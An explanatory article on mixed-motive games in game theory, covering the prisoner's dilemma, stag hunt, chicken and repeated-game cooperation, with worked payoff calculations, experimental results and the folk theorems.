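# Mixed-motive games: how competition and a shared interest in continued play shape cooperation

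## What a mixed-motive game is

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which two or more parties have reasons both to compete and to cooperate, because their interests partly conflict and partly coincide. A union and an employer play one when they negotiate over wages. Every extra dollar for one side comes from the other, yet both lose if a strike bankrupts the firm. So do two fishing fleets that compete for the same stock, and two states that dispute a border but would both suffer from a war over it. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose.

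The American economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the name "mixed-motive game" for "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition" in the players' relationship. The ambivalence lies in the relationship, since each player may be clear about what it wants. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister, had always known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side but had thought them separable until he read the book. In a wage dispute they are inseparable, because the union gets its leverage from threatening a strike that would harm the business both sides need.

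### Reading a payoff table

A game consists of players, the actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each possible outcome. The table below shows a game between two players, Row and Column, who choose their actions at the same time. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
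| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate, by taking the action that serves the joint interest, or defect, by taking the action that gains an advantage at the other's expense. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the customary names for the four payoffs: the temptation to defect (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0).

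The payoffs in the table should cover everything a player cares about. If they stood only for money, a perfectly rational player might cooperate out of concern for the other's income, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) points out. Including that concern would change the payoffs, and the table would then describe a different game.

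If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for Column. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs to reach this conclusion, and if both act on it, they get 1 each.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player who switches alone from mutual defection lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random with set probabilities.

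An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for everyone in it. Going from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. The other three cells allow no Pareto improvement, even the two lopsided ones, because any move away from 5 and 0 leaves the player who had 5 with less. The test therefore identifies waste but not unfairness.

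### From pure conflict to pure coordination

Schelling arranged games by how far the players agree in ranking the outcomes, and he used Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty to show the range. The two men are on separate trains, out of touch, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. The type of game they are playing depends only on the payoffs. If Holmes wins a prize when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins it when they choose the same one, the game is pure conflict, which game theorists also call zero-sum. If both win whenever they choose the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. A mixed-motive game falls between these two, because both men win only if they choose the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty gains more at the other.

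Players can fail to coordinate even when their interests align completely. In a pure coordination game from UMBC's teaching page *Review of Strategic Situations*, both players get 3 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

A two-player game can be classified by plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In pure conflict all the points lie on a falling line, and in pure coordination they all lie on a rising one. In a mixed-motive game, the line between at least one pair of points rises and the line between at least one other pair falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) rises, while the line from (0, 5) to (5, 0) falls.

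Schelling thought pure conflict was rare. He wrote that even a war would be pure conflict only if it were one of complete extermination. Games of pure conflict and games of pure common interest can also easily become mixed-motive games. A partner in a joint project introduces conflict if they can threaten to sabotage it unless the others pay. Enemies have something to bargain about if they can threaten each other with extra damage or offer compensation for restraint.

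### Four games, four kinds of trouble

The mathematician Albert Tucker created the story of the prisoner's dilemma to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at the RAND Corporation. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. The suspects' interests partly coincide, because both prefer mutual silence to mutual confession, but they also conflict, because each would most like to be the only one to confess.

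In this game, the obstacle to cooperation is the temptation to defect, which remains even when a player trusts the other. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate gains 2 by defecting (5 instead of 3), while one who is certain that the other will defect gains only 1 (1 instead of 0). The players also could not do better by taking turns exploiting each other, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. Many writers make this last condition part of the definition when the game is repeated.

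Lower the temptation below the reward and the problem changes. In the stag hunt, which takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these payoffs:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

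In the stag hunt, both hunters rank the shared stag first, and once both are hunting it, neither gains by switching to hare. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. The conflict appears only when their choices differ, because the one hunting hare eats and the one hunting stag goes hungry. Mistrust can therefore keep them from hunting stag. Each hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 0 from hunting stag alone, and 3 from hunting hare whatever the other does, so hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will do the same.

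A stag hunt can also have much higher stakes, such as war. In a version by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, two generals each get 4 if both keep the peace and 2 if both go to war. A general who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3, and the neighbour gets 0. Neither wants war, but each will prepare for it if they suspect that the other might. Schelling compared this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

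Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma think the stag hunt is the better model of cooperation in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that a single prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so the "problem" of reaching one cannot be solved. This objection is strong for a single meeting but much weaker when the players expect to meet again, because they are then playing a different game from the one in the table.

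Chicken is the game of two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The encyclopedia article *Chicken (game)* puts it in these numbers:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Both drivers want above all to avoid the crash, but they disagree about who should give way. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and in each of them exactly one driver swerves. If nothing indicates which driver should swerve, there is still a third equilibrium, in which each goes straight with probability 1/10. Swerving and going straight then have the same average payoff, −0.1, so neither driver has a reason to change, and they crash in one meeting out of a hundred. The danger is brinkmanship, in which each driver holds on a little longer in the hope that the growing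 risk will make the other yield. A driver who visibly can't give way wins, unless the other can't give way either.

Chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma if both players would rather crash than be the only one to swerve. The Swedish Academy gives the example of two states deciding whether to mobilise over a piece of territory, where backing down may be so humiliating that war seems preferable. In the drivers' table, this would mean a payoff of, say, −11 for swerving alone. Each driver would then do better by going straight whatever the other did, so both would go straight and crash. In any real dispute, it therefore matters a good deal whether the parties fear a joint disaster more than losing.

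In the game that textbooks call the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a boxing match and the other a ballet. MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes* gives the payoffs:

| | Column goes to boxing | Column goes to ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes to boxing | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row goes to ballet | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither is tempted to cheat on an agreement, since going alone to either event is worth nothing. They only disagree about which event to choose. If both randomise, then in equilibrium each chooses their own favourite with probability 3/5. They end up in different places 52 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get by giving in to the other.

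### What the term does not mean

A positive-sum game is one in which the players' gains can add up to more than their losses. The term describes total payoffs, while "mixed-motive" describes how the players rank the outcomes, so a game can be one without being the other. In the pure coordination table, the total is either 6 or 0, so the players can gain jointly, but their interests don't conflict and the game is not mixed-motive. In the chicken table, the totals are 0, 0, 0 and −20, so no outcome creates a surplus, but the drivers still share an urgent interest in avoiding the outcome that totals −20.

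The term "cooperative game theory" can also cause confusion. This branch starts from the binding agreements that players could make and asks which coalitions would form and how they would divide the gains. Nash described such coalitions as "enforced by an umpire". With an umpire, the two prisoners would sign a contract to stay silent, which would resolve their dilemma. Non-cooperative theory has no umpire, so players cooperate only if each finds it worthwhile when the time comes to act. Mixed-motive games can belong to either branch, but the hard cases are those in which nobody can enforce the bargain. Schelling's examples include firms whose price agreements the courts won't uphold and a union that cannot bind itself to a no-strike pledge.

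### The common interest in a game that lasts

Each of these tables describes a single round of play. When the same players repeat the interaction, game theorists call one round the stage game. Its table leaves out a second interest the players may share, which is to continue playing. Both want another round as long as playing it is worth more to each of them than what they would have without it.

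Schelling argued that many agreements are enforceable only because each party values the future opportunities it would lose by breaking the other's trust more than the immediate gain from cheating. He added that parties who will never meet again can sometimes create this incentive by dividing one exchange into many. For example, if two donors have each promised the Red Cross a million dollars on condition that the other gives as much, they can pay in small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith.

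How much a player values future rounds depends on the player's patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. The discount factor combines these two in a single number. How much the future matters to a player also depends on what keeps the game going.

In some games, the players' choices don't affect whether play continues. Neighbouring countries, for example, can't move away from each other. Nash assumed this kind of repetition in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, where he treated an indefinitely repeated game as one with a fixed probability of ending after each round. Because that probability is fixed, a player who defects can lose the other's cooperation but doesn't make the game more likely to end. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 table, the defector gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round. If the other player responds by defecting permanently, the defector then gets 1 instead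 of 3 in every later round.

Business partners, by contrast, can walk out. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma with a third action, opting out, which gives both players a payoff between P and R. If that payoff is 2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would rather leave with 2 than stay for 1. In experiments by the political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes, people who could opt out earned more on average than people who had to play. But the option to leave also weakens the punishment for defecting. A partner who leaves for good lowers the defector's payoff by only 1 per round (from 3 to 2), half the loss from permanent defection. A cheated partner can also hardly threaten to stay and defect forever when they would do better by leaving.

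In some mixed-motive games, the players' own conduct can destroy the game. The standard example is the pasture in Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), where each herder keeps the income from an extra cow while all of them share the damage to the grass. Suppose there are ten herders, and one more cow earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage. The owner bears only 0.2 of the damage and gains 0.8 overall, while the group loses 1. If enough herders reason this way, the pasture fails for all of them, including those who held back.

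The same possibility can be added to the prisoner's dilemma by giving each defection a 10 per cent chance of ending the game, after which both players get nothing. Even if the other player never retaliates, a defector then risks losing 3 in every later round, an expected loss of 0.3 per round. That risk alone outweighs an immediate gain of 2 only if the defector expects at least seven more rounds. The other player bears the same expected loss without gaining anything, and neither apology nor forgiveness can restart the game once it has ended.

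## How the prospect of further play can make cooperation pay

Whether the gain from defecting now outweighs the later losses depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff. It equals the player's patience multiplied by the probability of another round. Patience is the present value of a payoff certain to arrive next round, as a fraction of its full value. A player with patience 0.9 who expects play to continue with probability 0.8 has a discount factor of 0.72.

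The weights compound, so a payoff two rounds away counts for δ² of its value and one three rounds away for δ³. A payoff of x in this round and every later one is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). The same formula, with x = 1, gives the expected length of a game, so if play continues with probability 0.8 after each round, the players can expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds in all.

These calculations depend only on the product, so a patient player in a shaky relationship can have the same discount factor as an impatient player in a secure one. The calculations also assume that the probability of another round stays constant whatever the players do.

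### The grim-trigger condition

Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and defecting ever after. Suppose Column uses it. If Row always cooperates, Row gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). If Row defects now, Row gets T once. Column then defects forever, and Row's best reply is to defect as well, for P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

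Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Moving the terms in δ to the left and the others to the right gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R,

and dividing by T − P gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, the gain of 2 from defecting equals the value today of losing 2 in every later round. Row can't do better by defecting later, because the comparison after any number of cooperative rounds is the same as in round one.

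This makes mutual grim trigger a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. *Discounted Repeated Games* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) defines it as one in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every history, even those the players never expect to see. *Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) checks grim trigger in two cases. If everyone has cooperated so far, the condition on δ makes it worthwhile to continue. If anyone has defected, both players are due to defect forever and neither can gain by cooperating alone, so the threat is credible.

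Mutual grim trigger is subgame-perfect only if players respond to their own defections as well as their opponent's. Ray distinguishes a version in which each player looks only at the opponent's record. Under that version, a player who has just defected against a cooperator should cooperate in the next round, because the opponent has not yet defected. But the opponent will defect in that round, so the player would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

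A high discount factor δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply at any value of δ.

### Why tit-for-tat needs a higher discount factor

Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action. It punishes a defector only for as long as they keep defecting, which creates a new way to exploit it. If Column plays tit-for-tat, Row can alternate between defecting and cooperating. Column then cooperates each time Row defects and retaliates each time Row cooperates, so Row gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on.

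One cycle of this plan brings T − R = 2 extra in the first round and costs R − S = 3 in the second. The plan doesn't pay if the discounted cost is at least as large as the gain:

δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In the running example the threshold is 2/3. Row could also defect forever, but that plan has no advantage at 1/2 or above, as against grim trigger. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium only at 2/3 or above. The gap between the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. With Ray's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both thresholds are 1/2.

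If two players have patience 0.98 and expect play to continue with probability 0.6, their discount factor is 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, which lies between 0.5 and 2/3. The table gives the total discounted value of each plan.

| Row's plan | Against grim trigger | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.28 | 7.28 |
| Always defect | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | less than 6.43 | 7.64 |

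These players can sustain cooperation with grim trigger but not with tit-for-tat. More patience wouldn't make tit-for-tat work, since even perfect patience would raise δ only to 0.6. With patience at 0.98, the probability of another round would have to rise to about 0.68.

### The trouble with retaliating

Even when δ is above 2/3, mutual tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect in the running example. Suppose Row defects once, perhaps by mistake, while Column cooperates. Under tit-for-tat, Column defects in the next round while Row cooperates, and they keep swapping roles forever. Column can end the cycle by letting the first defection pass, because both will then cooperate from that round on. At δ = 0.8, forgiving is worth 15 to Column and retaliating only 13.9. Any player patient enough not to exploit tit-for-tat, with δ above 2/3, also does better by forgiving than by carrying out the punishment.

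Column is willing to retaliate only if δ is at most 2/3, while Row is willing to cooperate only if δ is at least 2/3. Both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3, which Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* calls a knife-edge condition. Even then, tit-for-tat isn't subgame perfect for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After both players have defected, tit-for-tat requires them to keep defecting. But either player could cooperate once and start the alternating cycle, which gives a higher payoff than permanent mutual defection whenever δ exceeds 1/4, as it does at 2/3.

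Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions under which mutual tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect. Their conditions imply that T − R must equal P − S and that δ must take one particular value. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, mutual tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is not subgame-perfect at any discount factor, because T − R is 2 and P − S is 1.

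They also proved more generally that if at least one player reacts only to the other's past actions, any equilibrium that stays subgame-perfect over a range of discount factors has both players defecting in every round. A tit-for-tat player can't tell an unprovoked defection from a deserved punishment, because that requires remembering one's own past actions. This is a serious flaw if mistakes are likely. It matters less between players who never make mistakes, since when the discount factor is above 2/3, neither has a reason to defect first as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

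### When both players know the last round

These calculations all assume that another round is always possible. Suppose instead that two rational players know they will play exactly ten rounds, and that their rationality is common knowledge. An argument called backward induction then implies that they will defect in every round.

Row and Column know that round ten is the last, so neither has any later cooperation to protect. Because both are rational, meaning that each always chooses the action with the highest payoff for themselves, both defect in round ten. Cooperating in round nine would make sense only if it could lead the other player to cooperate in round ten. Row knows that Column is rational and will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so Row defects in round nine, and Column reasons the same way.

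To choose a move in round eight, Row has to predict what Column will do in round nine, so Row must know that Column knows that Row is rational. Otherwise Row might think that Column would cooperate in round nine in the hope of a reward in round ten. Each earlier round requires one more layer of such knowledge. Common knowledge of rationality provides every layer, so the argument extends back to round one however long the game is. The players end up with 10 each instead of 30.

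There are several ways to avoid this conclusion, each of which rejects a different premise. A random ending removes the known last round. The economist Ariel Rubinstein went further and argued that people generally perceive even a short game of fixed length as endless. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) doubt this because they see no reason why otherwise rational players would treat twenty rounds as infinitely many. They also point out that modeling the game as endless does little to explain why people typically defect near the end.

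Players may also cooperate because they are less rational than the backward-induction argument assumes. In Roy Radner's epsilon-equilibrium, players are content to come close to their best possible payoff. Against grim trigger in the ten-round game, cooperating throughout earns 30 and defecting only in the last round earns 32, so a player who doesn't care about a difference of 2 may keep cooperating. The argument also doesn't apply to players who look only a few rounds ahead, because they don't work back from a distant last round.

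If each player suspects that the other might be committed to cooperating with anyone who cooperates, their rationality is not common knowledge. Even a rational player may then cooperate for a while to keep the other player thinking they might be committed in this way.

The argument also has an unstated premise that the stage game has only one equilibrium. Ray gives an example where this premise fails, in which two players play a three-action game twice. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 but is not an equilibrium of the stage game, because a player can get 6 by deviating. Two other outcomes are equilibria, one giving each player 4 and the other giving each player 1. The players can agree to cooperate in the first round, then play the better equilibrium in the second if both did so and the worse one otherwise. A player who deviates gains 1 in the first round but loses 3 in the second,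 so the plan works if δ is at least 1/3. The prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium to serve as a reward, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium.

Cooperation can also unravel in a game without a last round. Benoît and Krishna consider a prisoner's dilemma with R = 2, P = 0 and S = −3, in which the discount factor declines from round to round towards 1/2 but never reaches it. If T is 4, the grim-trigger threshold is exactly 1/2, and sufficiently patient players can cooperate forever. If T is 5, the threshold is 0.6, so the discount factor eventually falls too low to support cooperation. Players anticipate this and do not cooperate in earlier rounds either. Each player's only equilibrium payoff is then 0, however patient the players are at the start.

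### Random endings compared with fixed ones

People might cooperate more in longer games because of the length itself rather than because play might continue. To separate the two explanations, *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a known, fixed end. In the experiment, 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money through computer terminals and never met the same partner in more than one game.

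In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play continued. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives expected lengths of one, two and four rounds. In the other sessions, students knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each round. It excludes the first three games of each type, when students were still learning.

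| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 chance of another round | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| 1/2 chance of another round | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |

Students who knew when the game would end cooperated less from the first round, even though students in both kinds of session could expect equally many rounds. By the fourth round of the fixed game, cooperation had fallen to about the level in single-round games, which was 10.3 per cent in the same sessions. Overestimating the length of the random games can't explain the gap, because 92.7 per cent of participants in a separate check estimated the length correctly or too low.

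Dal Bó also tested the threshold by using two payoff tables. In both, T was 100 points and S was 10. One table had R = 65 and P = 35, which puts the grim-trigger threshold at 35/65, or 0.54. The other had R = 75 and P = 45, for a threshold of 25/55, or 0.45. With a continuation probability of 1/2, which falls between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3.2 per cent of rounds under the first table and 18.8 per cent under the second.

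That is good evidence that people respond to the incentives the theory identifies, but the second figure also shows that they often fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. With a 3/4 chance of another round, which is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium under either table, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds or fewer.

Players' expectations depend on more than the announced probability. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021) found, using data from many experiments with random endings, that the actual length of early games substantially affected cooperation in later ones. Games in Dal Bó's sessions with random endings averaged 1.91 and 3.73 rounds, close to the expected 2 and 4, so unusually long games are unlikely to explain his main result.

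### How slowly cooperation unravels

More than a third of Dal Bó's students cooperated at the start of a four-round game, although backward induction predicts that nobody would. Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on whether practice brings players closer to this prediction, as defection came sooner with experience in some and later in others. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, re-analysed data on 340 people from five experiments and ran a new one at New York University, in which students played 20 or 30 games of fixed length and were randomly rematched after each game.

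The new experiment had four versions, combining two game lengths (four or eight rounds) with two sets of payoffs. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. When only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" versions, and 87 and 5 in the "difficult" ones. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the first and last rounds of a game, for the first 15 games and for later ones.

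| | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Easy, four rounds | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Easy, eight rounds | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

In the eight-round games, people learned to cooperate more at the start and less at the end. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to the spread of threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round, as long as the other player does too, and then defects. Across the new experiment, 60 per cent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 85 per cent in the last. Beginners often defect early and then try to restore cooperation. As they settle on a threshold, these early defections disappear and cooperation in the opening rounds rises.

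Meanwhile, the thresholds move to earlier rounds, because the best reply to someone who will defect from round seven is to defect from round six. This is backward induction carried out one step at a time. Excluding breakdowns in round one, the most common round for cooperation to break down in the easy eight-round game moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Averages that combine this shift with the decline in stray defections can rise or fall, which explains much of the earlier disagreement.

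In a longer game, successful cooperation also earns more, while a player using grim trigger still risks being exploited only once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger does better than constant defection in a four-round game if the chance that the other player is also using grim trigger exceeds 1/5. In a ten-round game, the threshold is 1/17. Embrey and colleagues chose their payoffs so that this threshold was about 41 per cent in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two. This counts against the common view that people cooperate in long games mainly because they can't reason back through so many rounds.

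The researchers fitted a learning model to each participant's choices and simulated up to 1,000 games to look beyond the first 30. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent even after many games, although it was still slowly declining. Removing the most cooperative participants from the simulations had a limited effect on how quickly cooperation unravelled.

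Such people played a larger role in a much longer experiment. Mao, Dworkin, Suri and Watts (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the game for several days, but its timing levelled off after about a week. The researchers classed roughly 40 per cent of the players as "resilient cooperators". Their result comes from one group and one length of game, but they observed hundreds of games, whereas Embrey and colleagues had to extrapolate from 30.

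## What folk theorems prove and what they leave open

Row and Column can cooperate in every round if their discount factor is at least 0.5. They could also take turns exploiting each other, or cooperate in some rounds and defect in others. Folk theorems describe the range of average payoffs that patient players can get in equilibrium. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone had published it.

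A player's average payoff is their discounted total payoff multiplied by 1 − δ. Getting that average in every round would give the same discounted total, so a player who gets 3 in every round has an average payoff of 3.

### The range of possible payoffs

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some pattern of play would produce it. In the running example, the four cells of the table give the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1), with Row's payoff first. The feasible payoffs are all the points in the four-sided figure with these corners. To reach a point between two cells, the players can switch between those cells from round to round or choose one each round by tossing a coin that both can see.

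Some feasible payoffs are too low for a player to accept. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Column does Row the most harm by defecting, and Row's best reply is to defect too, so Row's minmax payoff is 1. Column's is also 1. No equilibrium gives either player a lower average, because each can secure 1 by defecting in every round. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) uses the standard term "individually rational" for payoffs that give every player at least their minmax payoff.

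The feasible payoffs that give both players at least 1 form a smaller region, with corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33). Play reaches the corner at (4.33, 1) if Column cooperates in every round while Row defects in two rounds out of three. Row can't average more than 4.33, because Column would then get less than 1 and would prefer to defect forever.

### What the theorem guarantees

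Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the version that most later work builds on. With two players, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff are the average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The theorem assumes that players see each other's past actions without error and can condition their play on a public random event, such as the coin toss. Without such an event, they can still get as close as they like to the chosen payoffs by switching between cells. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to players who see only noisy public signals, under an extra condition on what the signals reveal.

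The proof starts from a target path, which is a sequence of actions that produces the chosen payoffs. If a player leaves the path, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain. Punishing may lower the punishers' own payoffs, so Fudenberg and Maskin reward them afterward. Play moves to a path that gives each punisher slightly more than they would have received without carrying out the punishment. A punisher who shirks loses this reward and becomes the next player to be punished. Patient players will punish because a small permanent reward outweighs any loss that lasts for a fixed number of rounds.

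With two players, no bonus is necessary. After any deviation, both players take the actions that hold the other to the minmax payoff for a set number of rounds, then return to the target path. If either deviates from this plan, the count starts again. A player who deviates during the punishment gets at most the minmax payoff in that round and delays the return to the better path.

Older proofs instead used a chain of threats, in which players would punish an offender, anyone who failed to punish the offender, and so on. This works if players don't discount the future. With discounting, it can fail when punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender. Each threat must then be harsher than the one before, but making a punishment longer adds little to its severity because players give distant rounds so little weight.

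### Punishments harsher than a return to normal

In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax payoffs, so grim trigger carries the harshest possible threat. In many other games, players can threaten worse than the equilibrium of a single round. Ray shows this with a market example by the economist Dilip Abreu, in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output:

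| | Column: low | Column: medium | Column: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: low | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| Row: medium | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| Row: high | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

In the stage game's only equilibrium, both firms choose medium output and earn 7 each. They would both prefer low output, where they earn 10 each, but either could then get 15 by switching to medium. If they threaten to return to medium output forever if either firm deviates, they can sustain low output when δ is at least 5/8.

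The firms can sustain low output with less patience if they threaten a short price war. After any deviation, both firms flood the market for one round, lose 15 each, and return to low output. A firm that refuses to take part gets 0 in that round instead of −15, but faces the price war again in the next round. This plan works when δ is at least 0.6.

A third plan targets the offender, which produces low output forever and gets 0 while the other firm produces high output and gets 7. If the punishing firm cheats by switching to medium output, which would earn it 15, the two swap roles. The plan works if δ is at least 8/15, or about 0.53.

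But the punishment is itself an equilibrium, and the firms could play it from the first round. One firm would then earn 0 in every round, whereas it would earn 7 if the firms met only once. The threats that support better outcomes in a repeated game can therefore also support outcomes worse than those of a single meeting.

### How the versions differ

Folk theorems claim that a repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes, and Rasmusen (1992) attributes their variety to different definitions of "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". The original version used Nash equilibrium, so its proof only requires the other players to threaten an offender with the minmax payoff forever. It doesn't have to show that they would carry out the threat.

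The economist James Friedman published a version of the folk theorem in 1971 in which the threat is credible, because players go back to an equilibrium of the stage game. It covers only payoffs that give every player more than that equilibrium. This restriction excludes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium and minmax payoffs are both 1, but in Abreu's market it excludes any outcome that gives a firm 7 or less.

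Fudenberg and Maskin removed that restriction, but for three or more players they had to assume that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, for example, the payoffs must fill a solid shape rather than a surface or a line. Otherwise it may be impossible to reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender.

They use a three-player game to show what can go wrong. Each player chooses between two actions, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4. Even if the players randomise, at least one of them can always get an expected payoff of 1/4 or more in the current round. Let *a* be the lowest average in any equilibrium. By deviating, that player can count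 on at least 1/4 now and at least *a* afterwards, so *a* must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δ*a*, which simplifies to *a* ≥ 1/4. Greater patience doesn't lower this bound, because the punishers suffer exactly as much as the offender and nobody can compensate them.

In 1985, Benoît and Krishna proved a folk theorem for games with a known last round. It requires the stage game to have, for each player, one equilibrium that is better for that player than another. Players can then use the last rounds to reward or punish each other, as in Ray's three-action game. Benoît and Krishna's later synthesis treats every repeated game as a finite one followed by an "end-game", which may last a few rounds or forever. Players can sustain almost any payoffs above the minmax level if the end-game contains a large enough threat, but the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma contains no such threat.

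| Version | Main assumptions | Average payoffs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Endless play; threats need not be credible | All feasible payoffs above the minmax level |
| Friedman (1971) | Endless play; credible threats | Feasible payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium |
| Perfect version (1986) | Endless play; credible threats; two players, or as many dimensions as players | All feasible payoffs above the minmax level |
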